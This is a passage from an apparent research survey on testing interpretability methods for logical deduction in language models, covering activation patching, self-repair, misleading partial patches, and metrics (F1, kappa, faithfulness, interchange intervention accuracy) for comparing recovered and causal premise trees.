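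The third and fourth vectors also hold usable copies of the intermediate result, although patching them had no effect. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to any of the six vectors or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Unblocking any one of the first four vectors recovered most of the accuracy. Patching the third or fourth vector probably had no effect because the answer position still read the corrupted value from the other positions, which outweighed the one clean copy.

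With three steps, the model still formed both intermediate results. With four to 31 steps, only the last one or two intermediate results could be reliably decoded. The last number still had its direct route. Restoring clean states after corrupting an earlier number still recovered some accuracy, so the earlier numbers influenced the answer even though most of the intermediate results between them and the answer could not be reliably decoded.

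The arithmetic helps explain why the model could skip steps. If the next number in the list is 25, multiplying the running value by it leaves a remainder of 0 or 25 after division by 50, depending only on whether the value was even or odd, so all other information about the earlier steps is lost. Of the 49 possible numbers, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them loses some information, so the last few numbers often nearly determine the answer. When the divisor was changed to 41, which is prime, no step lost information. Accuracy then fell sharply, and even the last intermediate result could no longer be decoded. Liang and Pan found the same pattern on a second task where they could directly control how many steps lose information.

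Chains of implications can lose information too. If P3 is missing from the five-premise problem, C is false regardless of P1 and P2, so a model can answer without working out B. A test set with many such problems would make the edge from P1 to B look unimportant, even in a model that uses it when all three premises are present.

Influence can also skip over steps that exist. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one hidden vector at a time to zero in models trained with CODI or the similar method Coconut, and measured the effect at each later step. In models that wrote out their reasoning, most of the influence went from each step to the next. In the models with hidden vectors, it often bypassed the neighbouring steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early step to the last. Zeroing a vector changed the final answer on about 10% to 20%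 or more of GSM8K problems in several models, but mostly on less than 10% of problems in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Setting a vector to zero may disturb a model in unnatural ways, so the pattern of these effects is more informative than their size.

The route may depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) studied models that process both images and text. The model sees two images with the same made-up label, for instance two rows of objects in the pattern small, large, small. It must choose which of two new images should get the label. One has the same pattern with new objects, and the other has the original objects in a different pattern. The researchers used activation patching to find the attention heads in Gemma-4-26B that pushed its choice most strongly toward the image with the same pattern,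 then set those heads' outputs to zero.

| Heads set to zero | Same pattern chosen, direct answer | Same pattern chosen, reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest head | 86.7% | 100% |
| Three strongest heads | 50% | 100% |

Choosing at random would give 50%. Without the three heads, the model could no longer answer directly, but writing out its reasoning fully restored its performance. Each figure comes from 60 judgements, but a difference between 50% and 100% is too large to be chance. The clean and corrupted prompts differed in which position held the matching image, so the heads may transmit the position of the answer rather than the pattern itself. Removing the three heads also lowered scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, more than removing random heads did, which suggests they have a broader role.

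Minegishi and colleagues also ruled out a shortcut. In the original images, the objects in the wrong option had mixed shapes, while those in every other image shared one shape, so a model could have rejected the wrong option without noticing the pattern. After the researchers rebuilt the wrong options with a single shape, the results for six models changed by at most two points.

For deduction, the result means that a tree recovered from written steps needs to be tested on written steps, because disabling heads while the model answers directly tests a different computation. To find alternative routes within one computation, a researcher can block every candidate source together and then restore them one at a time, as Liang and Pan did.

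### Later layers compensate for the damage

A null result may also arise because the intervention changes how the rest of the model behaves. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer caused another to compensate, which is called self-repair. Self-repair differs from ordinary redundancy, where two routes both run on the clean prompt, because the compensating component changes its output in response to the removal. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups.

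Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads and observed self-repair in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary training text as well as on narrow tasks. The repair was partial and varied greatly from prompt to prompt, sometimes even overshooting the head's original effect. They describe two mechanisms:

- LayerNorm, a step before the model computes its logits, rescales the final vector to a standard size. If removing a head makes that vector a tenth shorter, LayerNorm magnifies the rest by about 11%. A remaining logit difference of 3 then becomes about 3.3, with no component having learned a backup.
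- A small number of neurons normally cancel part of what earlier components wrote. With the head gone there is less to cancel, so the answer loses less than the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

Self-repair could hide an edge in a deduction circuit. Suppose a head contributes 3 of the 4 points of logit difference on the clean five-premise prompt. Removing the head should leave a difference of 1, but later layers compensate and the difference only falls to 3.2. The difference on the corrupted prompt is −4, so the normalised effect is 0.8/8, or 0.1, and the head looks unimportant. To expose the repair, the researcher can freeze all later components, including the LayerNorm scaling, at their clean values and remove the head again. The difference then falls to 1, which gives an effect of 0.375. If the frozen and unfrozen effects differ this much, the unfrozen effect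 measures how well the model recovers rather than how much it normally relies on the head.

### Patches that work for the wrong reason

An intervention can also have an effect that doesn't reflect how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention put a model into states outside the range that natural inputs produce. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect the rest of the network. Others activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, which can produce the answer the researcher expected.

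Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a case in which a researcher patches only part of a state, such as a single direction that seems to encode "A is true". Suppose the state at some position has a direction u, which records whether A is true but is not read by any later component, and a direction w, which can change the answer but is 0 on both the clean and the corrupted prompt. Patching along the diagonal between them replaces the sum u + w with its corrupted value and leaves the difference u − w unchanged.

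| State | u | w |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | −1 | 0 |
| Clean, after patching the whole state | −1 | 0 |
| Clean, after patching along the diagonal | 0 | −1 |

Patching the whole state has no effect on the answer, because nothing reads u and w hasn't changed. Patching along the diagonal sets w to −1, a value that neither prompt produces, and may flip the answer. If it does, the researcher would conclude that the model reads A's truth value from this direction, although on real prompts it does not. A probe would seem to support that conclusion, since A's truth value is easy to read from u. The best check here is to compare the two patches, because a partial patch with a much larger effect than the whole-state patch is suspect.

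*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes how common such cases are in practice. Geometry alone can't settle this, because a direction the model does use may also have a component that later layers ignore. The important question is whether the component that drives the answer varies between real prompts.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models, the largest with seven billion parameters. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed later layers outside their usual range. Liu and Chen then turned a pathway off to see whether a successful patch had relied on it.

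Measuring how far a patched state lies from states on real prompts failed to identify successes that relied on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the patches that relied on a planted pathway tended to look more natural than the others. Methods that train a direction until swapping it gives the desired answer were especially vulnerable. In the three designs where the pathway visibly pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of these methods' successes on the same task came mainly from the planted pathways. This shows that such methods find hidden pathways where they exist, but not how often models have them.

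Liu and Chen's alternative checks the layers after the patch. It limits each later neuron to the range it takes on real prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successful patches on one task when the researchers deliberately kept the trained direction out of the part of the state that carried the real signal. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia support the view that the problem is uncommon in some models, but only for the kind of unnatural activity that the check can detect.

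### Before a null result counts against an edge

An intervention with no effect does not refute a recovered edge until the researcher has ruled out redundancy, self-repair and intervening at the wrong site. To rule out redundancy for the edge from P1 to B, the researcher corrupts the edge together with any direct path from P1 to the answer position, and removes any second proof of C from the prompt. To rule out self-repair, the researcher repeats the test with later components frozen.

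A wrong intervention site is harder to rule out, because the researcher may always have missed the right one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also studied Chameleon, a family of models that process images and text as one sequence of tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the direction that separates text from images lowered accuracy on a text-only navigation task by 27.6 points but did not lower it on a logic task. In the 30-billion-parameter model, they first estimated the corresponding direction from the model's token vocabulary or from synthetic image tokens, and removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When they estimated it from real images instead, removing it in the middle layers lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 33.2 points more than on the logic task.

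No fixed number of layers and positions guarantees a complete search, but a positive control can show that the chosen site can carry the edge. In the five-premise problem, the researcher can apply the same corruption at the same layers and positions and ask "is B true?" instead of "is C true?". If the answer about B flips, the corruption reaches the edge. If the answer about C still does not change with the other routes and the repairs disabled, the model has the edge but does not use it for C.

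## Scoring agreement between a recovered tree and a causal tree

There does not seem to be a standard score for how well a recovered tree matches the causal tree for the same problem. Hou and colleagues' S_P1 and S_P2 compare a probe's output with the gold tree, and the F1 in Nakamura's audits compares intervention results with the gold tree, but none of these scores compares probe output with intervention results. Most of the measures below are standard ways to compare graphs or test circuits, applied here to premise trees.

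The closest published score is for reasoning that a model writes out. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) draw a graph of the earlier steps that each step needs to follow. They then measure how much information the model takes from all earlier steps when it writes each new one. The unfaithfulness score is the share of this information that other steps add beyond the needed ones. If earlier steps supply 2 nats of information about a step, and the needed ones account for 1.5 of them, the score is 0.25. Higher unfaithfulness went with greater uncertainty about the answer but had only a weak or inconsistent link to whether the answer was correct. The score does not carry over to premises, because every quantity in it is conditioned on the whole problem. Premises are never nodes in the graph, so a step that relied on P4 instead of P1 would score the same.

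### The running example in numbers

Suppose a probe recovers the gold tree from the gather model, which reads P1, P2 and P3 directly at the answer position. Any of the five premises could feed B or C, and B could feed C, so there are 11 candidate edges.

| Candidate edges | Recovered tree | Causal tree |
|---|---|---|
| P3 to C | yes | yes |
| P1 to B, P2 to B, B to C | yes | no |
| P1 to C, P2 to C | no | yes |
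| P3, P4 and P5 to B, P4 and P5 to C | no | no |

The trees share one edge. Precision, the share of recovered edges that are causal, is 1/4. Recall, the share of causal edges that the probe recovered, is 1/3, and F1 is 0.29. The structural Hamming distance, the number of edges to add or remove to turn one tree into the other, is 5.

Even one shared edge is no better than chance. Two random sets of four and three edges would share 4 × 3 / 11 = 1.09 edges on average, and 79% of such pairs would share at least one. Cohen's kappa builds this correction into the score:

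kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The trees agree on 6 of the 11 candidates (0.545), counting those that both leave out. Chance agreement for trees of these sizes is 0.562, so kappa is about −0.04.

If the researcher instead scores which premises matter, both trees include P1, P2 and P3 and exclude P4 and P5, so precision, recall and kappa are all 1. Two trees can therefore have the same leaves but disagree completely about how the model combines them. S_P1 scores only the leaves, so it can't detect this disagreement, and neither can any comparison between a probe and single-premise ablation.

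Kappa also depends on which edges count as candidates. If the prompt had 45 more distractors that neither tree uses, there would be 101 candidates, and kappa would rise to 0.26 with the same trees. F1 would stay at 0.29, since edges missing from both trees don't affect it. A sensible candidate list excludes edges the model could not have, such as one from a later position to an earlier one.

### Where to cut off weak effects

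Interventions produce effects of every size, and a tree needs a yes or no for each edge. Suppose a model relies mainly on the direct route but also has a weaker chain, with these illustrative effects:

| Edge | Effect | In the recovered tree |
|---|---|---|
| P3 to C | 0.90 | yes |
| P2 to C | 0.80 | no |
| P1 to C | 0.55 | no |
| P1 to B | 0.40 | yes |
| P2 to B | 0.35 | yes |
| B to C | 0.30 | yes |
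| The other five | 0.02 or less | no |

At a threshold of 0.5, the causal tree has three edges and F1 is 0.29. At 0.25, it has six edges, including all four in the recovered tree, and F1 is 0.80. At 0.85, only the edge from P3 to C remains and F1 is 0.40. A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing these results can therefore report either a high or a low F1.

Average precision avoids the choice. It is the mean of the precisions at the ranks of the recovered edges, with candidates ranked by effect. The recovered edges are at ranks 1, 4, 5 and 6, with precisions of 1, 1/2, 3/5 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.69. A random ranking of so few candidates would score 0.49 on average, higher than most readers would guess, so this baseline should appear next to the result.

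When the probe gives a confidence for each edge, the researcher can correlate the confidences with the effects. But a rank correlation over all edges can mislead, because most edges have effects near zero and their order is noise. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compares two gradient-based estimates of edge importance in GPT-2 small. The original method's ranking of all edges correlated better with the results of real patching, but a variant that averages the gradient over several points identified more of the 50 or so most important edges, and its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better. The paper therefore measures the overlap between the top n edges in the estimated ranking and the top n in the patching ranking. In the table above, two of the four edges with the largest effects are in the recovered tree, an overlap of 0.5.

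The score can also weight each edge by its effect. The effects of the six main edges sum to 3.3, and the recovered edges account for 1.95 of that, or 59%. This is similar to Liu and colleagues' split between information from needed steps and information from elsewhere. Hanna and colleagues suggest a weighted graph edit distance for the same reason, and encourage researchers to publish a score for every edge so that others can compute it.

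A cut-off can also be based on how stable an effect is instead of how large it is. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that recomputed edge scores on many resamples of the data and dropped edges whose score changed sign. For premise trees, an edge would count only if its effect had the same sign across most resamples of the problems.

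### Direct edges or every ancestor

A tree can list only direct dependencies, or also the indirect ones, in which case it contains P1 to C whenever it contains P1 to B and B to C. The full list is called the transitive closure. It makes a large difference to the example:

| What the researcher compares | Shared | F1 | Edges that differ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises that matter | 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
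| Direct edges | 1 | 0.29 | 5 | −0.04 |
| Transitive closure | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.48 |

The right edges to score against depend on the intervention. Replacing P1 in the prompt measures its total effect on C through all routes, while path patching measures its effect along one route. If a researcher tested the chain model by editing premises and scored the result against direct edges, the extra edges from P1 and P2 to C would count as errors, and a recovered tree that is exactly right would have an F1 of 0.80.

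The distinction between direct and indirect influence matters just as much for written reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) notes that resampling a sentence measures both kinds of influence together, whereas the paper's masking method is meant to measure only direct effects.

### Several proofs and many problems

In the seven-premise problem, C follows from P1, P2 and P3, and separately from P6 and P7. Suppose the probe recovers the first proof and the interventions show that the model uses the second. If the researcher scores each tree against the gold proof that fits it best, both get an F1 of 1 even though they have no edge in common, so these scores don't measure how well the trees match each other. Merging the proofs into a single gold graph of six edges lowers the F1 to 0.80 for the first proof and 0.50 for the second, although both proofs are complete. Scoring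 against the best fit is fairer, provided that the random baseline is also scored against its best fit.

A study of many problems can either score each problem and average the scores, or average the effects across problems and score a single tree. Suppose a model follows the chain on some problems and gathers the premises directly on the rest, with effects of 0.9 on the edges it uses and 0.05 on the others. Suppose also that the threshold is 0.5 and the recovered tree is always the gold tree.

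| Share of problems solved by the chain | Mean of the per-problem F1 scores | F1 of the average tree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.71 | 1.00 |

In the 50% case, the average tree keeps only the edge from P3 to C and doesn't match the tree for any single problem. In the 60% case, it is identical to the gold tree, so it doesn't show that the model solved 40% of the problems another way. Scoring each problem separately is safer, and reporting the spread of the scores as well as their mean would reveal such a mixture.

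### Baselines and ceilings

A recovered tree should beat simple guesses that don't use the model. One guess links a premise to a conclusion whenever the premise mentions the conclusion's letter. In the five-premise problem, this gives the edges P2 to B, P3 to B and P3 to C. The guess has an F1 of 0.57 against the gold tree and 0.33 against the gather model's causal tree. The probe that recovered the whole proof has a slightly lower F1 against the causal tree, 0.29.

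Nearness is another simple cue. JeaniceK and colleagues found that written sentences often depend most on the one just before, so a guess that links each step to its predecessor may score well. Graphs of written reasoning are also very sparse. In *ReasoningFlow*, the average step has between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming edges, although one model wrote about 456 steps per competition problem. A score that gives credit for correctly leaving out edges would therefore be close to perfect for almost any sparse graph.

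The strictest baseline for a logic dataset ignores the model and always outputs the gold tree. If the model follows the gold tree on 90% of problems and gathers on the rest, this baseline has a mean F1 of 0.93 against the causal trees. A probe adds information only if it scores higher, which requires it to detect the problems on which the model departs from the proof.

The upper limit on agreement is usually below 1 because different causal measurements don't fully agree. Bogdan and colleagues compared their resampling and masking methods on 20 solutions to math problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The mean rank correlation between the two sets of sentence-to-sentence effects was 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Attention from a selected group of heads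 had a correlation of 0.22 with the resampling effects. This is about as high as the agreement between the two interventions, though the comparison is loose because the attention score rates individual sentences, not pairs of sentences.

Repeating the causal test on a fresh sample gives another ceiling on the agreement a probe can reach. If the two runs correlate at 0.5, a probe that read the true effects perfectly would correlate with either run at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

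Errors in the gold graph can also lower the score, even when the probe is right. For formal problems a program computes the graph exactly, but for ordinary reasoning a person or a language model has to annotate it. ReasoningFlow's human annotators agreed on edges with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 (a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect). The best language model ReasoningFlow tested had an edge F1 of only 0.646 against the human graphs.

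### Testing what the tree predicts

Overlap weights all edges equally, though the model may depend on only a few of them. A behavioural score instead measures whether the model still works when only the edges in the tree can carry the relevant information. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies this idea to written reasoning. It finds the concepts that are active both when a model writes its reasoning and when it predicts the answer, subtracts them from the model's state during the prediction, and measures how much the answer's probability drops. If the probability barely drops, their activity in both steps is little evidence that the concepts support the answer.

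Faithfulness is the usual score for circuits. Hanna and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where b and b′ are the full model's results on the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is its result on the clean prompt when every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted values. In the running example, b is +4 and b′ is −4. If the clean version of P1 can reach the answer only by the route in the recovered tree, through the end of P2 and the end of P3, the gather model still outputs −4, and faithfulness is 0. If it can travel only by the route in the causal tree, directly to the answer position, the result is +4 and faithfulness is 1.

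Hanna and colleagues tested how well overlap predicts faithfulness by running the circuit for one task on another task. Across pairs of tasks in GPT-2 small, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of nodes that the two circuits have in common. Most of this correlation came from circuits with almost nothing in common, which fail on each other's tasks, and nearly identical circuits, which succeed. Between these extremes, overlap predicted little. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other", then "gems") and the circuit for naming a country from its capital had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is symmetrical, so it can't represent this difference. Which edges a circuit contains can also matter more than how many. On a task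 about matching verbs to their subjects, the circuits from the original gradient method were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first feedforward block.

A test can show that a graph's nodes are influential without showing that its edges are right. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) evaluated a learned graph by intervening on the nodes that the graph marks as influential, which changed later states far more than intervening on random nodes did. This result supports the choice of nodes, but a graph with the same influential nodes and some wrong edges might well pass the same test.

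### How faithfulness scores shift with the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the score depends heavily on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. They list six such choices, including whether to replace whole components or single edges, what to replace them with, and whether to do so at every token position. The seven earlier studies they reviewed all used different combinations.

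Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the John and Mary task recovered 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues changed the method, some scores for the same circuit rose above 100% and others fell below 0%. Replacing edges gave much higher scores than replacing components. Scores also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 89%, while averaging the two percentages gives 138%. Across prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

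The formulas also differ. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, while Hanna and colleagues first subtracted the corrupted result from both. In the running example, a circuit with a logit difference of +2 recovers 50% by the first formula and 75% by the second.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports a score far outside the range from 0 to 1, a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in a small Pythia model. It reports 0.07 for a circuit in a Gemma model and takes this low score as a sign that the circuit needs many more features.

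Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on these models because the accepted circuit included edges that matter only when the researcher replaces states with zeros, while the methods used states from other prompts. One such edge carried only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. When the accepted circuit was defined with the same kind of replacement as the methods used, all three recovered it perfectly. A causal tree of premises likewise depends on the intervention used to find it, so a probe can get different scores against a tree from zero ablation and one from resampling, with both scores correct.

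### Scores that do not depend on circuit size

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), addresses the threshold problem by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the resulting faithfulness curve. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so a distance of 0 is best. The distance is better for judging agreement, because the ratio rises when a circuit outperforms the model. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, one entry that Arad and colleagues describe reached a ratio of 2.43, whereas a circuit that matched the model at every size would have a ratio of 1.

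Across four kinds of task and four pretrained models, random circuits had distances of 0.68 to 0.75. The best method overall, Hanna and colleagues' gradient-averaging method, had distances of 0.00 to 0.22. Later entries to the shared task improved on this in some cases by combining several methods or dropping unstable edges, but on the John and Mary sentences the baselines were already close to 0.

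The benchmark also includes a small model trained to implement a known circuit, so that Mueller and colleagues could check edges directly with AUROC. Three of the methods show how far the two kinds of score can diverge:

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Circuit-model distance on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.68 to 0.75 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.49 |
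| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.22 to 0.83 |
| Averaged gradients | 0.71 | 0.00 to 0.22 |

Information flow routes, which link two components when the output of one resembles the input of the other, are the benchmark's closest match to a recovered tree. They found the known edges as well as averaged gradients did, but on three of the 11 combinations of model and task, their circuits matched the model's behaviour less closely than random circuits did. These two results come from different models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a method that finds the right edges may still produce a circuit that doesn't match the model's behaviour.

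The result for exact patching matters even more for causal trees, because most researchers would treat exact patching as the ground truth. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effects of changing single edges may not predict the effect of changing many together. A causal tree built edge by edge therefore needs its own test of faithfulness before anyone uses it to judge a probe.

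### Swapping an intermediate conclusion

Faithfulness shows whether a set of edges is enough, but not whether the state at the end of P2 stands for "B is true". Interchange intervention accuracy tests claims of that kind. It comes from causal abstraction, a theory developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues and set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which treats both the network and a simpler algorithm as causal models. The procedure is close to causal scrubbing:

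1. Write the proposed algorithm as a causal model, here B = P1 and P2, then C = B and P3.
2. Choose a base prompt and a source prompt.
3. In the algorithm, set B to the value it has for the source prompt and note the answer.
4. In the network, replace the state that supposedly holds B with the state from the source prompt, and note the answer.
5. Repeat for many pairs. The score is the share of pairs on which the two answers agree.

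Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition, using 17 + 25 as the base, 30 + 47 as the source, and an algorithm with a variable for carrying the one. Only the base requires a carry, so after the swap the algorithm answers 32 instead of 42. If the network also answers 32, the pair counts as a match.

A network can answer every question correctly and still fail some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a toy network that is right on all four possible inputs. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two intermediate variables, there are 32 swaps. The network fails six of them, so it scores 81.25%.

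The score can also be high for the wrong algorithm. Suppose each of P1, P2 and P3 comes in two versions, one that supports the proof and one that breaks it, as in "A implies B" and "G implies B". This gives eight prompts and 64 ordered pairs of prompts. The researcher swaps the state at the end of P2 and expects that state to encode B.

| Model | All 64 pairs | The 12 pairs where the swap should change the answer |
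|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100% | 100% |
| Relay | 100% | 100% |
| Gather | 87.5% | 50% |
| Any model that ignores the swapped state | 81% | 0% |

The gather model never forms B, yet it agrees with the chain algorithm on seven of every eight pairs. Most pairs are uninformative because the answer stays "false" whatever happens to B. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling of source prompts can leave out the crucial cases. The relay model, which passes P1 and P2 along without combining them, gets a perfect score even on the informative pairs, so the score cannot replace the test that separates the head's output from the feedforward block's.

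B may also be spread across many neurons that hold other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the score to such cases by rotating the state and swapping only some of the resulting directions. In Mueller and colleagues' results, this method did best overall when it learned the directions from the proposed algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B answers 96% of the addition problems correctly, but the method's score for the carry variable was 54% on average over layers and 65% at the best layer. Accurate answers are therefore weak evidence that the model adds the way a schoolchild would. The low score could also mean that the researchers did not find where the model represents the carry, and a high score could come from learned directions that use an unnatural pathway, as in Liu and Chen's experiments.

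Researchers generally treat the result as a matter of degree. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithful a proposed algorithm is. *PLOT* (2026) points out that choosing a site specifies an intervention, but not how to translate the state's values into the algorithm's. So a researcher could show that swapping a state changes B without being able to read B's value from that state.

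### What to report

Every comparison between a recovered tree and a causal tree should also include the gold tree, since the two can agree merely because both match the proof. The researcher should also separate the problems the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Circuit studies often discard the wrong answers, as Mueller and colleagues do when they score causal variables, but a recovered tree would be most useful for explaining these failures.

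| Comparison | When the model answers correctly | When the model answers incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered against gold | A high score means that the proof is readable | A high score means that the probe shows a proof the model did not complete |
| Causal against gold | A low score points to a shortcut or another valid route | The missing edges suggest where the deduction broke |
| Recovered against causal | A high score matters most on problems where the causal tree departs from gold | A high score means that the probe could help to explain the error |

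For the gather model's correct answer about C, the recovered and gold trees are the same, so their F1 score on direct edges is 1.00 and each scores 0.29 against the causal tree. These scores show that the probe has found the proof but not the model's route to the answer.

The scores mean little without the settings behind them:

- the candidate edges, and whether the trees list direct edges or all ancestors;
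- the intervention, the replacement values, and the layers and positions;
- the threshold, fixed on separate problems, with average precision next to F1;
- the rule for problems with several proofs;
- the results for random trees, the word-overlap and nearness guesses, and a guess that always returns the gold tree;
- the agreement between two causal methods, or between two runs of one;
- the faithfulness of both trees, since a causal tree that fails this test can't serve as the standard for a probe.

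The researcher should also report the spread of scores across problems and plan for enough wrong answers. A model with 95% accuracy makes only ten errors on 200 problems, too few to compare trees on. Deeper proofs or more distractors will produce more errors, but the researcher then has to compare correct and incorrect answers at the same depth and prompt length, or the difference in scores may only reflect harder problems.
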